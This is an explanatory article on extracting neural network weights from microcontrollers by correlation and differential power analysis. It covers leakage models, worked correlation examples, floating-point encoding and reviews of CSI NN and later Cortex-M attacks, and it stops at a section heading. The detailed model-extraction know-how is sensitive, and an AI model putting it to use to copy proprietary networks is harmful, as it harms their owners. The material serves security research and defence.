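# Recovering neural network weights by correlation and differential power analysis

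## How power measurements can reveal a number inside a chip

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. The network multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the products and turns the totals into an answer. Many trained networks now run on small chips inside sensors and other devices, where a buyer can use the network but has no ordinary way to read the weights. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues point out in *SCA Strikes Back* that training one model can cost more than a million dollars, which gives its owner reason to keep the weights secret from competitors who would want them.

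Power analysis can recover a number inside a chip from measurements made outside it. The current a chip draws and the electromagnetic field around it both depend slightly on the data it is processing. Someone who feeds the chip known inputs and measures either one can guess a weight, predict the measurements it implies, and compare them with the real ones. The technique dates from the late 1990s, when researchers used it to target encryption keys in smart cards. Researchers have applied it to neural networks since about 2018.

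Statistical power analysis has two main versions. Differential power analysis (DPA) sorts the measurements into two groups and compares their averages. Correlation power analysis (CPA) scores each guess at the hidden number with a correlation coefficient, and most work on recovering neural network weights uses it. Authors also use "DPA" loosely for both versions, and some write "CEMA" for correlation analysis of electromagnetic measurements.

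### Why switching bits draws current

Digital chips consist of transistors that work as switches, and a bit is a high or low voltage on a wire or in a memory cell. To change a bit, the chip has to charge or discharge a small capacitance. During the change, a brief short-circuit current also flows through the gate. A bit that keeps its value draws very little current. The total current therefore depends on how many bits change, which depends on the data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a processor adding two bytes, where more transistors may switch for hexadecimal A7 and B9 than for 01 and 00.

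The attacker puts a small resistor, for example 50 ohms, in the chip's supply line, records the voltage across it, and divides by the resistance to find the current. Alternatively, the attacker can hold an electromagnetic probe close to the chip. The recording of one run is called a trace. A one-millisecond run sampled five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. The equipment was already cheap in 1999, when Kocher, Jaffe and Jun introduced the method in *Differential Power Analysis* and put the price of a usable digital sampler at under $400.

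### Hamming weight and Hamming distance

To test a guess, an attacker needs a leakage model, which is a rule for predicting the measurement from the data inside the chip. Most published work uses one of two simple rules.

The Hamming weight (HW) of a value is the number of 1 bits in it. The four-bit values 0110 and 0101 both have an HW of 2. The Hamming distance (HD) between two values is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other. Going from 0110 to 0101 flips the last two bits, so the HD is 2, even though the HW stays the same.

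Since current flows when bits change, HD is closer to the physics. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004), wrote the relationship as a straight line:

W = a · HW(D ⊕ R) + b

Here W is the measured power, D is the new value and R is the "reference state", the value the same wires held just before. The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) marks the bits in which D and R differ, so HW(D ⊕ R) is the Hamming distance. The constant a is a scale factor, and b covers everything else, including offsets, noise and unrelated activity. If R is zero, as on chips that clear the bus between transfers, HW(D ⊕ R) reduces to HW(D), the Hamming weight of D.

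The linear model fits simple hardware well. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, of the smart-card maker Gemplus, often found correlations of 60% to more than 90% between model and measurement across a range of chips. On one 8-bit chip, the reference states were a memory address and an instruction code, which shared the bus with the data. An attacker may not know such details in advance, and using the wrong model weakens the correlation. In *Attacking State-of-the-Art Software Countermeasures*, Tillich and Herbst (2008) measured an 8-bit smart card that leaked both the Hamming weight (HW) and the Hamming distance (HD) of its data. Their best correlation was 0.458 with the HW model and 0.257 with the HD model. Attackers usually apply the same two models to electromagnetic measurements, as Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater note in *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*.

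### Differential power analysis

The original attack needs a step in the computation that combines a known value with a small piece of the secret. The cipher AES has such a step near its start, where it combines one byte of the message, X, with one byte of the key, K, and looks up the result in a public table called the S-box to get S[X ⊕ K]. An attacker who knows X can calculate this output for each of the 256 possible values of K.

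For each guess, the attacker goes through the recorded traces and predicts one chosen bit of the S-box output. Traces with a predicted 1 go into one group and traces with a predicted 0 into the other. The attacker then averages each group and subtracts, at every time point j:

Δ[j] = (average of traces with predicted bit 1) − (average of traces with predicted bit 0)

If the guess is right, one group contains the traces where the bit was 1 and the other contains those where it was 0, so the difference between the groups' averages spikes at the moments when the chip handles that bit. If the guess is wrong, the predicted bit is correct only about half the time. The groups are then close to random samples of the same traces, and the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate.

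The effect can be far too small to see in any one trace. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 AES encryptions on a smart card with a known key. At the first S-box lookup, readings averaged 116.9 units when the lowest output bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Readings within each group had a standard deviation of about 10, so a single reading is weak evidence of the bit's value. But with about 2,000 traces in each group, chance would move the difference between the averages by only about 0.3 units, so a gap of 5 is unmistakable. When they treated the key byte as unknown, the correct value, 103, produced large spikes, while wrong values produced much smaller ones or a nearly flat line.

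In DPA, wrong guesses can also produce spikes, which Brier and colleagues call ghost peaks, and collecting more traces does not fix this. In their example from DES, an older cipher, two different key guesses lead to the same prediction for one output bit on 56 of the 64 possible inputs, so a wrong guess sorts most of the traces correctly. The other bits in the same machine word add to the problem, because DPA treats them as random noise even though they vary together with the target bit. In one test, the ranking of guesses had settled after 200 traces but was still ambiguous.

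### Correlation power analysis

CPA predicts the whole word. For each guess, the attacker calculates the intermediate value for every trace, converts it to an HW or HD, and asks how well those predictions track the measurements. The score is the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[ Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ]

In this formula, hᵢ is the predicted leakage for trace i, tᵢ is the measurement at one time point of that trace, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. The correlation ranges from −1 to +1. It does not depend on the magnitude of the scale factor a or on any constant offset in b, so the attacker does not need to know either. The attacker computes the correlation at every time point for each guess and picks the guess with the highest peak.

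On the 8-bit chip where DPA had given ambiguous results with 200 traces, CPA found all eight parts of the first-round DES key with 40 traces. The correct guesses had correlations between 87% and 92%, and the best wrong guesses between 67% and 77%. This comparison somewhat overstates CPA's advantage, because the experimenters had already worked out the chip's reference state and knew how its software stored the tables.

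The same paper also shows that if the model predicts only l of the m bits in a word, the correlation is multiplied by √(l/m). Predicting 4 bits out of 32, for example, cuts it to about a third. This matters for neural networks because an attacker can work on a large number piece by piece, though with a weaker signal.

A wrong guess scores close to the right guess when the two make similar predictions. If the right guess has a true correlation of ρ with the measured power, a wrong guess has a true correlation of c · ρ, where c is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. For example, c is 0.75 for an 8-bit word when the guessed reference state is wrong in one bit.

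### From a cipher key to a weight

A neural network is made of neurons, and each one performs the same small calculation. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, describe it as a weighted sum plus a constant, the bias, followed by a fixed non-linear function:

y = activation(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values are the neuron's inputs, the w values are its weights, and b is its bias. A microcontroller typically computes the products one at a time and keeps a running total, called the partial sum.

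The product w₁x₁ plays the same role as S[X ⊕ K] in the cipher. It combines a known input that varies from run to run with a secret that stays the same. Each guess for w₁ gives a different series of products, and so a different series of Hamming weights to compare with the traces. The chip also loads the weight itself from memory, but that step contributes the same amount to every trace, so it produces no variation to correlate with the guesses. Profiled attacks can overcome this, because the attacker first measures the leakage on a device whose weights they can set. Batina and colleagues target the moment when the processor writes the product back to memory, because multiplication routines differ from chip to chip but the result always has to be stored.

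Once the attacker knows the first layer's parameters, they can calculate its outputs. Those outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the attacker can repeat the attack there.

Wrong guesses close to the true value are harder to rule out when the target is a multiplication than when it is an S-box. Cipher designers choose S-boxes that scramble their input, so a key guess with one wrong bit usually predicts a quite different output. A weight guess that is off by one part in a million predicts a product that is off by the same proportion, and the leading bits hardly change. Small errors matter less for a network, though, because it usually still works if its weights are slightly off, whereas a key with one wrong bit is useless.

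### A worked example

Suppose a chip holds a secret four-bit weight between 0 and 15, and its power use follows the Hamming weight (HW) of the product of that weight and the input. The attacker sends five inputs, takes one power reading for each, and tests the candidate weights 3, 7 and 11. The readings below are invented and include a little noise. Each candidate's column gives the product and, after the arrow, its HW.

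| Input | Reading | Candidate 3 | Candidate 7 | Candidate 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.3 | 9 → 2 | 21 → 3 | 33 → 2 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 15 → 4 | 35 → 3 | 55 → 5 |
| 7 | 14.1 | 21 → 3 | 49 → 3 | 77 → 4 |
| 9 | 13.6 | 27 → 4 | 63 → 6 | 99 → 4 |
| 13 | 15.2 | 39 → 4 | 91 → 5 | 143 → 5 |
| Correlation r | | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.97 |

For candidate 11, the predictions average 4 and the readings average 14.0. The predictions deviate from their average by −2, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the readings deviate from theirs by −1.7, 0.8, 0.1, −0.4 and 1.2. Multiplying each prediction's deviation by the matching reading's deviation and adding the products gives 5.4. The squared deviations add up to 6 for the predictions and 5.14 for the readings, so r = 5.4 / √(6 × 5.14) = 0.97. Candidate 11 has the highest correlation, and it is the weight used to make up the readings.

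Candidate 3 comes close, but a worse problem is that this attack can never distinguish weights 3, 6 and 12. Doubling a whole number shifts its bits one place to the left without changing how many 1s it has, so all three weights predict the same Hamming weights for every input. The choice of inputs also matters. For the five inputs here, a weight of 15 always gives a product with exactly four 1 bits, so its predictions never vary and the correlation is undefined.

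### How chips store weights

Real weights are usually fractions and can be negative, so the bits an attacker has to predict depend on the number format.

The 32-bit floating-point format of the IEEE-754 standard divides a number into three fields. One bit holds the sign s, the next eight hold the exponent e, and the last 23 hold the mantissa, which supplies the digits after the leading 1. For ordinary numbers the value is:

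(−1)ˢ × 1.mantissa × 2^(e − 127)

For example, −0.75 is −1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its sign bit is 1, its exponent field is 126 (01111110 in binary), and its mantissa field is a 1 followed by 22 zeros. The exponent field spans two bytes. The first byte contains the sign bit and the top seven exponent bits, and the second contains the last exponent bit and the top seven bits of the mantissa.

The effect of an error depends heavily on which field it is in. The gap between one floating-point number and the next, called a unit in the last place or ULP, is about 0.00000006 for numbers between 0.5 and 1. An error of that size in a weight will almost never matter, but a wrong exponent bit at least doubles or halves the weight, and a wrong sign bit reverses its effect. "Recovering a weight" can therefore mean anything from finding a rough value to bit-exact recovery, in which every stored bit is correct. Floating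 point removes the doubling problem in the worked example, because doubling a weight changes the product's exponent and therefore its stored bits.

Many networks on small chips instead use integers, often of eight bits, with a scale factor that converts them to real values. Negative integers are normally stored in two's complement, where the top bit has a negative value. In eight bits, the top bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32 and so on down to 1, so the range is −128 to 127. The number 3 is 00000011 and −3 is 11111101, so their Hamming weights are 2 and 7. In a 32-bit register, where a chip may well keep its partial sums, the Hamming weights are 2 and 31. A change of sign can therefore be one of the most visible events in a power trace.

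A 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible values, compared with 256 for a key byte. Attackers therefore guess one byte or one field at a time, or limit the search to plausible values.

### What the attacker needs

Most of the experiments assume that the attacker has the device, or can get a probe close to it, and only observes it. They also assume that the attacker knows the inputs, and often chooses them. Random inputs are enough, so no training data is needed. The weights are assumed to stay the same throughout, so thousands of traces all carry information about them. Méndez Real and Salvador describe the typical attacker as someone who has legally obtained a copy of a trained network and wants to replicate it. They do not count feeding it arbitrary inputs as tampering, since any user may do that.

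The attacker also has to know the network's architecture, including the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the activation functions. This is either public or recovered in an earlier stage of the attack. That stage can be quite easy on a microcontroller that computes neurons one after another, because individual neurons show up as repeated patterns in a single trace.

The early papers differ on how much else the attacker must know. Kocher and colleagues wrote that DPA needs little or no information about the target's implementation, since the spikes show where the leak is. Brier and colleagues replied that nobody conducts such an attack without some reverse engineering first. For neural networks, the second view seems closer to the truth. An attacker has to know which weight is multiplied by which input, in what order, and in what number format, and has to align the traces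 so that the same multiplication occurs at the same time point in each.

These attacks also usually assume that the device has no protection against power analysis. Batina and colleagues considered this assumption "(unfortunately) true almost everywhere in practice".

### How many traces it takes

A correlation r computed from a limited number of traces, N, varies around its true value, so a wrong guess can score highest by chance. Analysts usually estimate how many traces they need using Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1+r)/(1−r)), which is approximately normally distributed with variance 1/(N − 3).

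Compare the right guess, with true correlation ρ, to a wrong guess whose true correlation is zero. If their scores are independent, the difference between the transformed values has a variance of 2/(N − 3). Requiring the average difference to be z standard deviations above zero gives:

N ≈ 3 + 8 · ( z / ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)) )²

For 99.99% confidence, z is 3.72. With ρ = 0.1, the logarithm is 0.2007 and N is about 2,750. When ρ is small, the formula is close to 28/ρ², so halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed. At ρ = 0.01, N is about 277,000. For the smart card that Tillich and Herbst measured, the formula gives about 116 traces with the HW model and about 400 with the HD model.

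Researchers have long estimated how many samples an attack needs. Mangard's *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA* (2004) gives a statistical method for calculating this number, so that designers can compare protections before building a chip. The standard textbook, *Power Analysis Attacks*, has a section on the same calculation with its own rule of thumb.

The formula covers only a single wrong guess, but an attacker has to rule out all of them. With a 0.01% chance of error per guess, the chance that at least one of 255 wrong guesses scores higher than the right one could reach 2.5%. If the attacker guesses two bytes at once, there are 65,535 wrong guesses, and six or seven of them would be expected to score higher.

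More seriously, the formula assumes that wrong guesses have no correlation with the measurements. Lomné, Prouff and colleagues (2014), in *How to Estimate the Success Rate of Higher-Order Side-Channel Attacks*, report that success rates calculated from Fisher's transformation do not match experiments well. The main reason is that the method treats the scores of wrong guesses as independent of the right guess's score. But all guesses are scored against the same traces, and the scores of similar guesses rise and fall together.

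A rough correction is possible when noise dominates the traces. A rival whose predictions correlate with the right ones at c has a true score of cρ, so the gap to detect shrinks from ρ to ρ(1 − c). Part of the noise cancels, because both scores contain it. The net result is:

N ≈ 2z² / (ρ²(1 − c))

With ρ = 0.1 and c = 0.75, this gives about 11,000 traces, four times the standard estimate. At c = 0.99 it gives about 277,000. If two floating-point weights differ only in the last bit of the mantissa, their products with the same input agree in nearly all bits. This puts c close to 1, so recovering the last few bits can take far more traces than recovering the first few. For the integer weights 3 and 6 in the worked example, c is exactly 1, and no number of traces will separate them. The attacker has to measure a different operation, such as a later partial sum, where adding 3x to a known total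 gives a different number of 1 bits than adding 6x.

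## Floating-point weights on simple microcontrollers

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) recovered 32-bit floating-point neural network weights from two small microcontrollers by correlating guesses with electromagnetic measurements. Most later work starts from this method. A large part of it is deciding how much precision an attacker can give up to keep the search short.

### Chips and measurements

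The first target was the ATmega328P, an 8-bit microcontroller that the researchers chose because it gives clean measurements. The second was the ARM Cortex-M3, a 32-bit processor running at 84 MHz on an Arduino Due board. Its signal is noisier, but similar processors are used in wearables, smart home devices and cryptocurrency hardware wallets. The researchers trained each network on another computer, wrote it in C and compiled it for the chip. They opened the chip package and held a small electromagnetic probe close to the chip, although they expected the attack to work on a closed package with a better antenna and setup.

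*A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) points out that neither chip multiplied floating-point numbers in dedicated hardware. A software routine multiplied them in many small steps, and its running time depended on their values. The same step therefore occurred at slightly different times in different traces, which spread the leakage over several clock cycles and lowered the correlation.

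### How one product becomes four bytes

An 8-bit processor handles one byte at a time, so it keeps a 32-bit number in four registers. The weight 2.43, for example, equals 1.215 × 2¹ and is stored as 0x401B851F, where 0x marks a hexadecimal number and every two digits make one byte.

| Byte | In binary | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 01000000 | Sign (0), then the top seven exponent bits (1000000) |
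| 1B | 00011011 | Last exponent bit (0), then the top seven mantissa bits (0011011) |
| 85 | 10000101 | The next eight mantissa bits |
| 1F | 00011111 | The last eight mantissa bits |

The full exponent field is 10000000, or 128, and subtracting 127 gives the power of two, 1.

The product of a weight and an input has the same format. The compiled program writes the product to memory with four consecutive store instructions, one for each byte. Each byte leaks at a different time, so the attacker can test predictions for one byte without interference from the other three. The table below shows what the chip would store for three inputs when the weight is 2.43.

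| Input | Product | Stored bytes | Hamming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.215 | 3F 9B 85 1F | 6, 5, 3, 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.701 | 3F D9 BA 5E | 6, 5, 5, 5 |
| −0.3 | −0.729 | BF 3A 9F BF | 7, 4, 6, 7 |

The attacker can measure the bytes separately but, unlike with a cipher key, cannot guess them separately, because every mantissa bit of the weight can affect the last byte of the product. But the product's leading mantissa bits depend almost entirely on the weight's leading mantissa bits, so the attacker can search for those first and ignore the rest.

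### Searching in steps of 0.01

Batina and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the candidates. In one, the attacker assumes the weight lies between −N and N and tests values at a fixed spacing p, which gives 2N/p candidates. They set N to 5, based on earlier experiments with similar networks, and p to 0.01. That makes about 1,000 candidates, or about 500 while the attacker seeks only the mantissa and can skip negative values.

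They recorded 1,000 traces for each experiment, with random inputs between −1 and 1. For every candidate and every trace, they multiplied the candidate by the input, took the Hamming weight of each of the three bytes of the product that hold mantissa bits, and correlated these predictions with the measurements. They counted a candidate as correct if its mantissa was within 0.01 of the true one.

For the weight 2.43, the correct candidates stood out in all three bytes, but so did some incorrect ones. Doubling a floating-point number changes only its exponent, so 2.43 and 4.86 have the same mantissa, and multiplying them by the same input gives products that also share a mantissa. A search that looks only at the mantissa therefore cannot distinguish them. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on another chip, where the best candidates for a weight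 of 1.43 included its half, its quarter and its negative.

The choice of 2.43 also made the test easier than it would be for most trained weights. Since 2.43 is a multiple of 0.01, one candidate matched it exactly and predicted every byte of every product. For a weight of 2.4337, the nearest candidate would be 2.43, which is off by 0.15%. That error is enough to make its predictions for the last byte of the product practically random. Its predictions for the top seven mantissa bits would still be right for most inputs, so the attack could succeed, but with only part of the signal.

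### Searching seven mantissa bits

The other search works on the mantissa directly. The attacker multiplies 1.mantissa of the input by 1.mantissa of the candidate. If the product is 2 or more, the attacker halves it and raises the exponent by one, then in either case keeps the first 23 bits after the leading 1. There are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, possible mantissas. Batina and colleagues tested only the top seven bits, because those bits share a register, and set the other 16 to zero, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 candidates.

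This search found the right leading bits for a weight of 1.635. For 0.89, it seemed to fail: a wrong mantissa had a higher correlation than the one the researchers were looking for. The reason is rounding. In floating point, 0.89 is 1.78 × 2⁻¹, and seven mantissa bits can represent only multiples of 1/128. The fraction 0.78 is 99.84/128, which lies between two candidates:

- 99/128 has the bits 1100011, which are the true first seven bits of the mantissa. With zeros after them, the weight is 0.88671875, which is too low by about 0.0033.
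- 100/128 has the bits 1100100. The weight is then 0.890625, which is too high by about 0.0006.

The attack returned 0.890625. Its bits do not match the first seven bits of 0.89, but it is the nearest value with a seven-bit mantissa, so its products are closest to the real ones. The researchers counted this as a success, since the error appears only in the fourth decimal place. (A figure caption in their paper gives the recovered value as 0.896025, with two digits swapped.)

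The largest error that this search allows follows from the spacing of the candidates. Write the weight as w = 1.f × 2ᴱ, where f stands for the mantissa bits and E is the exponent after subtracting 127. Neighbouring candidates are 2⁻⁷ × 2ᴱ apart, so the nearest one, ŵ, is at most half that distance from w. Since 1.f is at least 1,

|ŵ − w| / |w| ≤ (2⁻⁸ × 2ᴱ) / (1.f × 2ᴱ) ≤ 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.39%

The relative error can be largest for weights just above a power of two, and about half as large for weights just below the next one. For a weight of 0.89, the error is 0.07%. If the attack truncated the mantissa to seven bits instead of rounding it, the maximum error would double from 0.39% to 0.78%.

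With steps of 0.01, the error is at most 0.005 for any weight. That is 0.2% of a weight of 2.43 but 10% of a weight of 0.05, and any weight smaller than 0.005 rounds to zero. Small weights are common. In PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, the default starting weights for a fully connected layer with 784 inputs lie within about ±0.036, a range that contains only seven of the candidates. The seven-bit search has the same relative precision for small and large weights, so it suits such a layer much better.

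### The sign and the exponent

After finding the mantissa, the attacker still has to find the exponent and the sign. The exponent is usually easy to see in the top byte of the product. If the input is 0.5, a weight of 2.43 gives a product whose top byte is 3F, with six 1 bits, while a weight of 4.86 gives 40, with only one. The sign changes a single bit of that byte. The inputs in this experiment included positive and negative values, so the product's sign bit varied from trace to trace and the attacker could correlate with it.

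Batina and colleagues covered this stage briefly, plotting the correct values standing out in the two top bytes and writing that the sign and exponent "can be recovered similarly" to the mantissa. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Make Shuffling Great Again* that nobody had yet described these steps in full. They gave a full description as a first step towards testing a defence. They attacked a Cortex-M4 running a small network with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. They varied one input at random, held the others at 0.5, and tested 401 candidate weights from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.01.

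For each candidate weight, the attack correlated the Hamming weight of the whole 32-bit product with the traces. To find the exponent, it grouped the candidates by exponent, scored each group by the highest absolute correlation of any member, and chose the group with the highest score. It repeated this for the sign and for three pieces of the mantissa. A few hundred of the 2,000 collected traces were enough to recover a weight of 1.43.

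Recovering each part of the weight separately makes the result easier to see but adds no information. The group containing the best-scoring candidate overall always ranks first, so each recovered part is that candidate's. Puškáč and colleagues argue that separate recovery is important because the true weight hardly stands out from the best wrong candidate in a direct comparison. As with 2.43, the weight was a multiple of 0.01, so the candidate list contained its exact value.

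In *Extracting Machine Learning Models from IoT ML Accelerators*, Treff, Tiemann and colleagues also confirmed byte-by-byte recovery of 32-bit weights on a Cortex-M4 board. They set every input except one to zero, so only one product at a time contributed to the neuron's total. This requires more control over the inputs than the original attack, which used random ones.

### Moving to a 32-bit processor

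On the Cortex-M3, Batina and colleagues recovered a weight of 2.453 with about twice as many measurements as on the 8-bit chip. Recording 200 extra measurements took less than a minute.

It is less clear how the method was adapted for the 32-bit chip, and Joud and colleagues note that the 2019 paper does not mention any adaptation. A 32-bit processor can write the whole product with a single instruction, so the four bytes can leak at once instead of at four separate moments. If an attacker predicts only one byte, the other three act as noise. By the √(l/m) rule from the previous section, predicting 8 bits out of 32 halves the correlation, which would quadruple the number of traces needed if nothing else changed. Predicting all 32 bits avoids this loss but requires a candidate whose low bits are also accurate.

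### From one weight to a whole network

The procedure that Batina and colleagues set out for a whole network has four steps:

1. Recover the weights that connect the inputs to a neuron in the first layer, one at a time. Then use them to calculate the neuron's weighted sum for every trace.
2. Work out where the layer ends. The attacker tests each new neuron twice, first assuming that it receives the network's inputs and then that it receives the outputs of the neurons already recovered. The assumption with the higher correlation is taken as correct.
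3. Identify the activation function from its running time, and use it to calculate the layer's outputs.
4. Treat those outputs as the known inputs of the next layer, and repeat.

The third step was straightforward on the 8-bit chip. ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, took about 6 microseconds. Softmax, which turns the last layer's sums into probabilities, took about 814. The S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid had similar averages, 185 and 189 microseconds, but tanh sometimes finished in 52, while sigmoid always took at least 152. The pattern of times across different inputs also helps distinguish the two.

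The researchers put the total number of correlation tests at no more than

2 × N × n × 2ᵈ

where N is the number of layers, n is the size of the largest layer, and d is the number of bits they search in each weight. The factor of 2 comes from testing each neuron under both assumptions. A full search has d = 32, but they suggest 16 bits as a cheaper option, which leaves 65,536 candidates. From this formula they concluded that the attack "scales linearly with the size of the network", with no limit on the number of layers or neurons. The same traces can serve for every layer.

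The formula includes one analysis for each input to a layer, not one for each weight. This can work because the weights that share an input leak at different times, so a single analysis of a long trace can reveal all of them. But the trace gets longer with every neuron added. The effort, measured by the amount of data to process, is therefore proportional to the number of weights, which roughly quadruples when every layer doubles in width.

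The formula also assumes that a weight deep in the network is as easy to recover as one in the first layer. The attacker knows the network's inputs exactly but has to calculate the inputs to later layers from recovered weights, which contain errors. Rounding weights to the nearest 0.01 produces errors with a standard deviation of about 0.003. In a neuron with 200 inputs close to 1, these would typically change the sum by about 0.04. If the correct output is around 1, only about the first four mantissa bits of the calculated value are reliable, and the attacker bases every prediction for the next layer on that value.

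Batina, Bhasin and colleagues had already claimed linear scaling in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, before the experiments on larger networks. Their largest test network then had three hidden layers with 16 neurons in total. Méndez Real and Salvador wrote in their 2021 survey that the scaling and the loss of precision still needed evaluation on larger and deeper networks. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues tested the scaling in simulation and found that the number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth.

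### The recovered networks

The 2019 paper reports two larger floating-point networks on the Cortex-M3. Both were multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before. (A third network, a convolutional one, used 8-bit integers.)

| | DPAcontest v4 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify power traces from a cipher | Recognize handwritten digits |
| Hidden layers | 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | Four layers of 200 neurons |
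| Original accuracy | 60.9% | 98.16% |
| Accuracy of the recovered network | 60.87% | 98.15% |

The DPAcontest network is itself a power analysis tool. It takes 50 points from a trace and predicts a Hamming weight from 0 to 8. Batina and colleagues chose it because security laboratories use such networks to evaluate products and treat the networks as trade secrets.

One run of the network lasted 9.8 milliseconds, too long for the oscilloscope to capture easily at a useful resolution, so the researchers recorded two neighbouring layers at a time. They averaged ten runs into each trace to reduce noise, which took slightly over a second per trace, and realigned the traces for each neuron they attacked.

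The MNIST network is much larger. With one input for each of the 784 pixels, it has about 279,000 weights. The recovered copy got one fewer of the 10,000 test images right, and its average weight error was 0.0025. (Méndez Real and Salvador quote this as 0.0025%, but the original figure is an absolute error.)

If the true weights are spread evenly between multiples of 0.01, rounding each to the nearest multiple gives errors between 0 and 0.005, with an average of 0.0025. The reported average matches this, so it is consistent with an attack that picked the best available candidate for nearly every weight. In that case, the accuracy mainly shows that this network tolerates weights rounded to two decimal places.

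Accuracy is also a weak test of how closely a copy matches the original, because two networks can each classify 98% of images correctly but misclassify different ones. Joud and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who wants a network that performs well and one who wants its predictions to match the original's. Rounded weights are enough for good performance, but matching the original's predictions, for example to plan further attacks on it, requires much more precise weights.

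### Precision, biases and missing detail

Joud and colleagues called CSI NN a milestone but criticised it on several points, including its precision of 0.01, which they considered low. They set out to recover weights far more exactly.

They also noted that the paper does not cover recovering biases, which the attacker needs to calculate each neuron's output. The attack cannot find a bias by testing products, because the bias is never multiplied by an input. Batina and colleagues include a bias in their definition of a neuron, but their procedure passes the sum of the products directly to the activation function. That works if the biases are zero or already known. Otherwise, even with the correct weights, the attacker calculates the wrong outputs for the first layer and so has the wrong inputs for the second.

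Joud and colleagues' other main criticism was that Batina and colleagues' paper does not describe in detail how the attack gets from one weight to a complete network. The plots show only a few weights, while the MNIST network has hundreds of thousands. Batina and colleagues report that they followed the same procedure for the two large floating-point networks and met no additional difficulties, but they don't give the number of traces or the errors in each layer. Joud and colleagues add that the code is not available and that the paper does not state the compiler settings, which affect whether each product is written to memory. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) repeats their concerns about biases, errors that spread from layer to layer, and the effect of ReLU on the inputs to later layers.

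Published descriptions of how much CSI NN recovered differ. The 2019 paper describes "full reverse engineering" of the networks. Qaiss and colleagues, including Batina, list CSI NN among the attacks that recovered only a few weights from shallow layers of small models.

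## Precise weights, signs and biases on a processor with a floating-point unit

Larger microcontrollers often include a floating-point unit (FPU), a circuit that can multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers in a single clock cycle. Joud and colleagues attacked one such chip, an Arm Cortex-M7, by correlating guesses with electromagnetic measurements. They recovered a few weights exactly and others with errors of a few millionths or less. They also recovered the signs of weights in small groups of neurons, but left recovering biases as an open problem.

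An FPU takes the same time for every multiplication, whatever the operands, so the traces line up without the repeated realignment that CSI NN needed. The chip also stores the whole product with one instruction, so the attacker gets a single measurement for all four bytes. In the earlier example of a weight of 2.43 and an input of 0.5, that measurement would reflect only the total Hamming weight, 19, and not the bytes' separate weights of 6, 5, 3 and 5.

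A roughly correct candidate predicts part of that total correctly, and the remaining bits act as noise. By the √(l/m) rule, a candidate with 16 of the 32 bits right gives about 71% of the full correlation. It can therefore still stand out, and its correlation rises as the attacker corrects more bits.

### Chip, code and measurements

The board was an STM32H7 with 2 MB of flash memory and 1 MB of RAM, enough to hold an 8-bit version of the image classifier MobileNet. The researchers fitted a 25 MHz quartz crystal to steady the clock and ran the processor at that speed, well below its maximum. They held the probe near an unopened chip, which makes the attack harder than with the opened package in CSI NN.

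Each trace was the average of 50 runs with the same inputs, which reduces random noise by a factor of about seven. The trace counts below are for averaged traces, so 3,000 traces required 150,000 runs of the program.

Joud and colleagues wrote their own C programs and compiled them without optimisation, so the processor wrote the result of every multiplication to memory, where the attack could target it. An optimising compiler would often keep a running total in a register and write only the final total to memory. The researchers left that case for later work.

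They also wrote a version of ReLU that takes the same time for every input. It turns the test "is the sum positive?" into a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros, then combines the mask with the bits of the sum, so the processor executes the same instructions either way. Over thousands of runs, the standard deviation of its running time was less than one clock cycle.

The attacker in this study does not need to see the network's outputs, but has a second copy of the device to find out when each multiplication happens. Even in an averaged trace of a network with only 64 weights, individual neurons were hard to make out, unlike on the 8-bit chip.

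### How the weight determines the product

The attack predicts all 32 bits of a product c = a × b from the sign S, exponent field E and mantissa field M of the two numbers:

S_c = S_a ⊕ S_b

E_c = E_a + E_b − 127

M_c = M_a + M_b + 2⁻²³ × M_a × M_b

The exponent rule subtracts 127 because both exponent fields already include that offset. The mantissa rule comes from multiplying out the two numbers. If f = M / 2²³ is the fraction after the leading 1, then

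(1 + f_a)(1 + f_b) = 1 + f_a + f_b + f_a f_b

If the last three terms add up to 1 or more, the FPU halves the result and raises the exponent, as in CSI NN's seven-bit search. In either case, it rounds the mantissa to 23 bits.

One of the weights from the experiments is 0.793281, or 1.586562 × 2⁻¹. An input of 0.6 is 1.2 × 2⁻¹. The two fractional parts, 0.5866 and 0.2, and their product, 0.1173, add up to 0.9039, so the weight times the input is 1.9039 × 2⁻², or 0.476. With an input of 0.7, or 1.4 × 2⁻¹, the three terms add up to 1.2212, so the significands multiply to 2.2212. The FPU halves this to 1.1106 and raises the exponent by one, giving 1.1106 × 2⁻¹, or 0.555.

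The formula also limits how much an error in a guess can grow. An error of ε in the weight's fraction changes the sum of the three terms by ε(1 + f_x), where f_x is the input's fraction. Because f_x is less than 1, this change is always less than 2ε.

### Narrowing the interval around a weight

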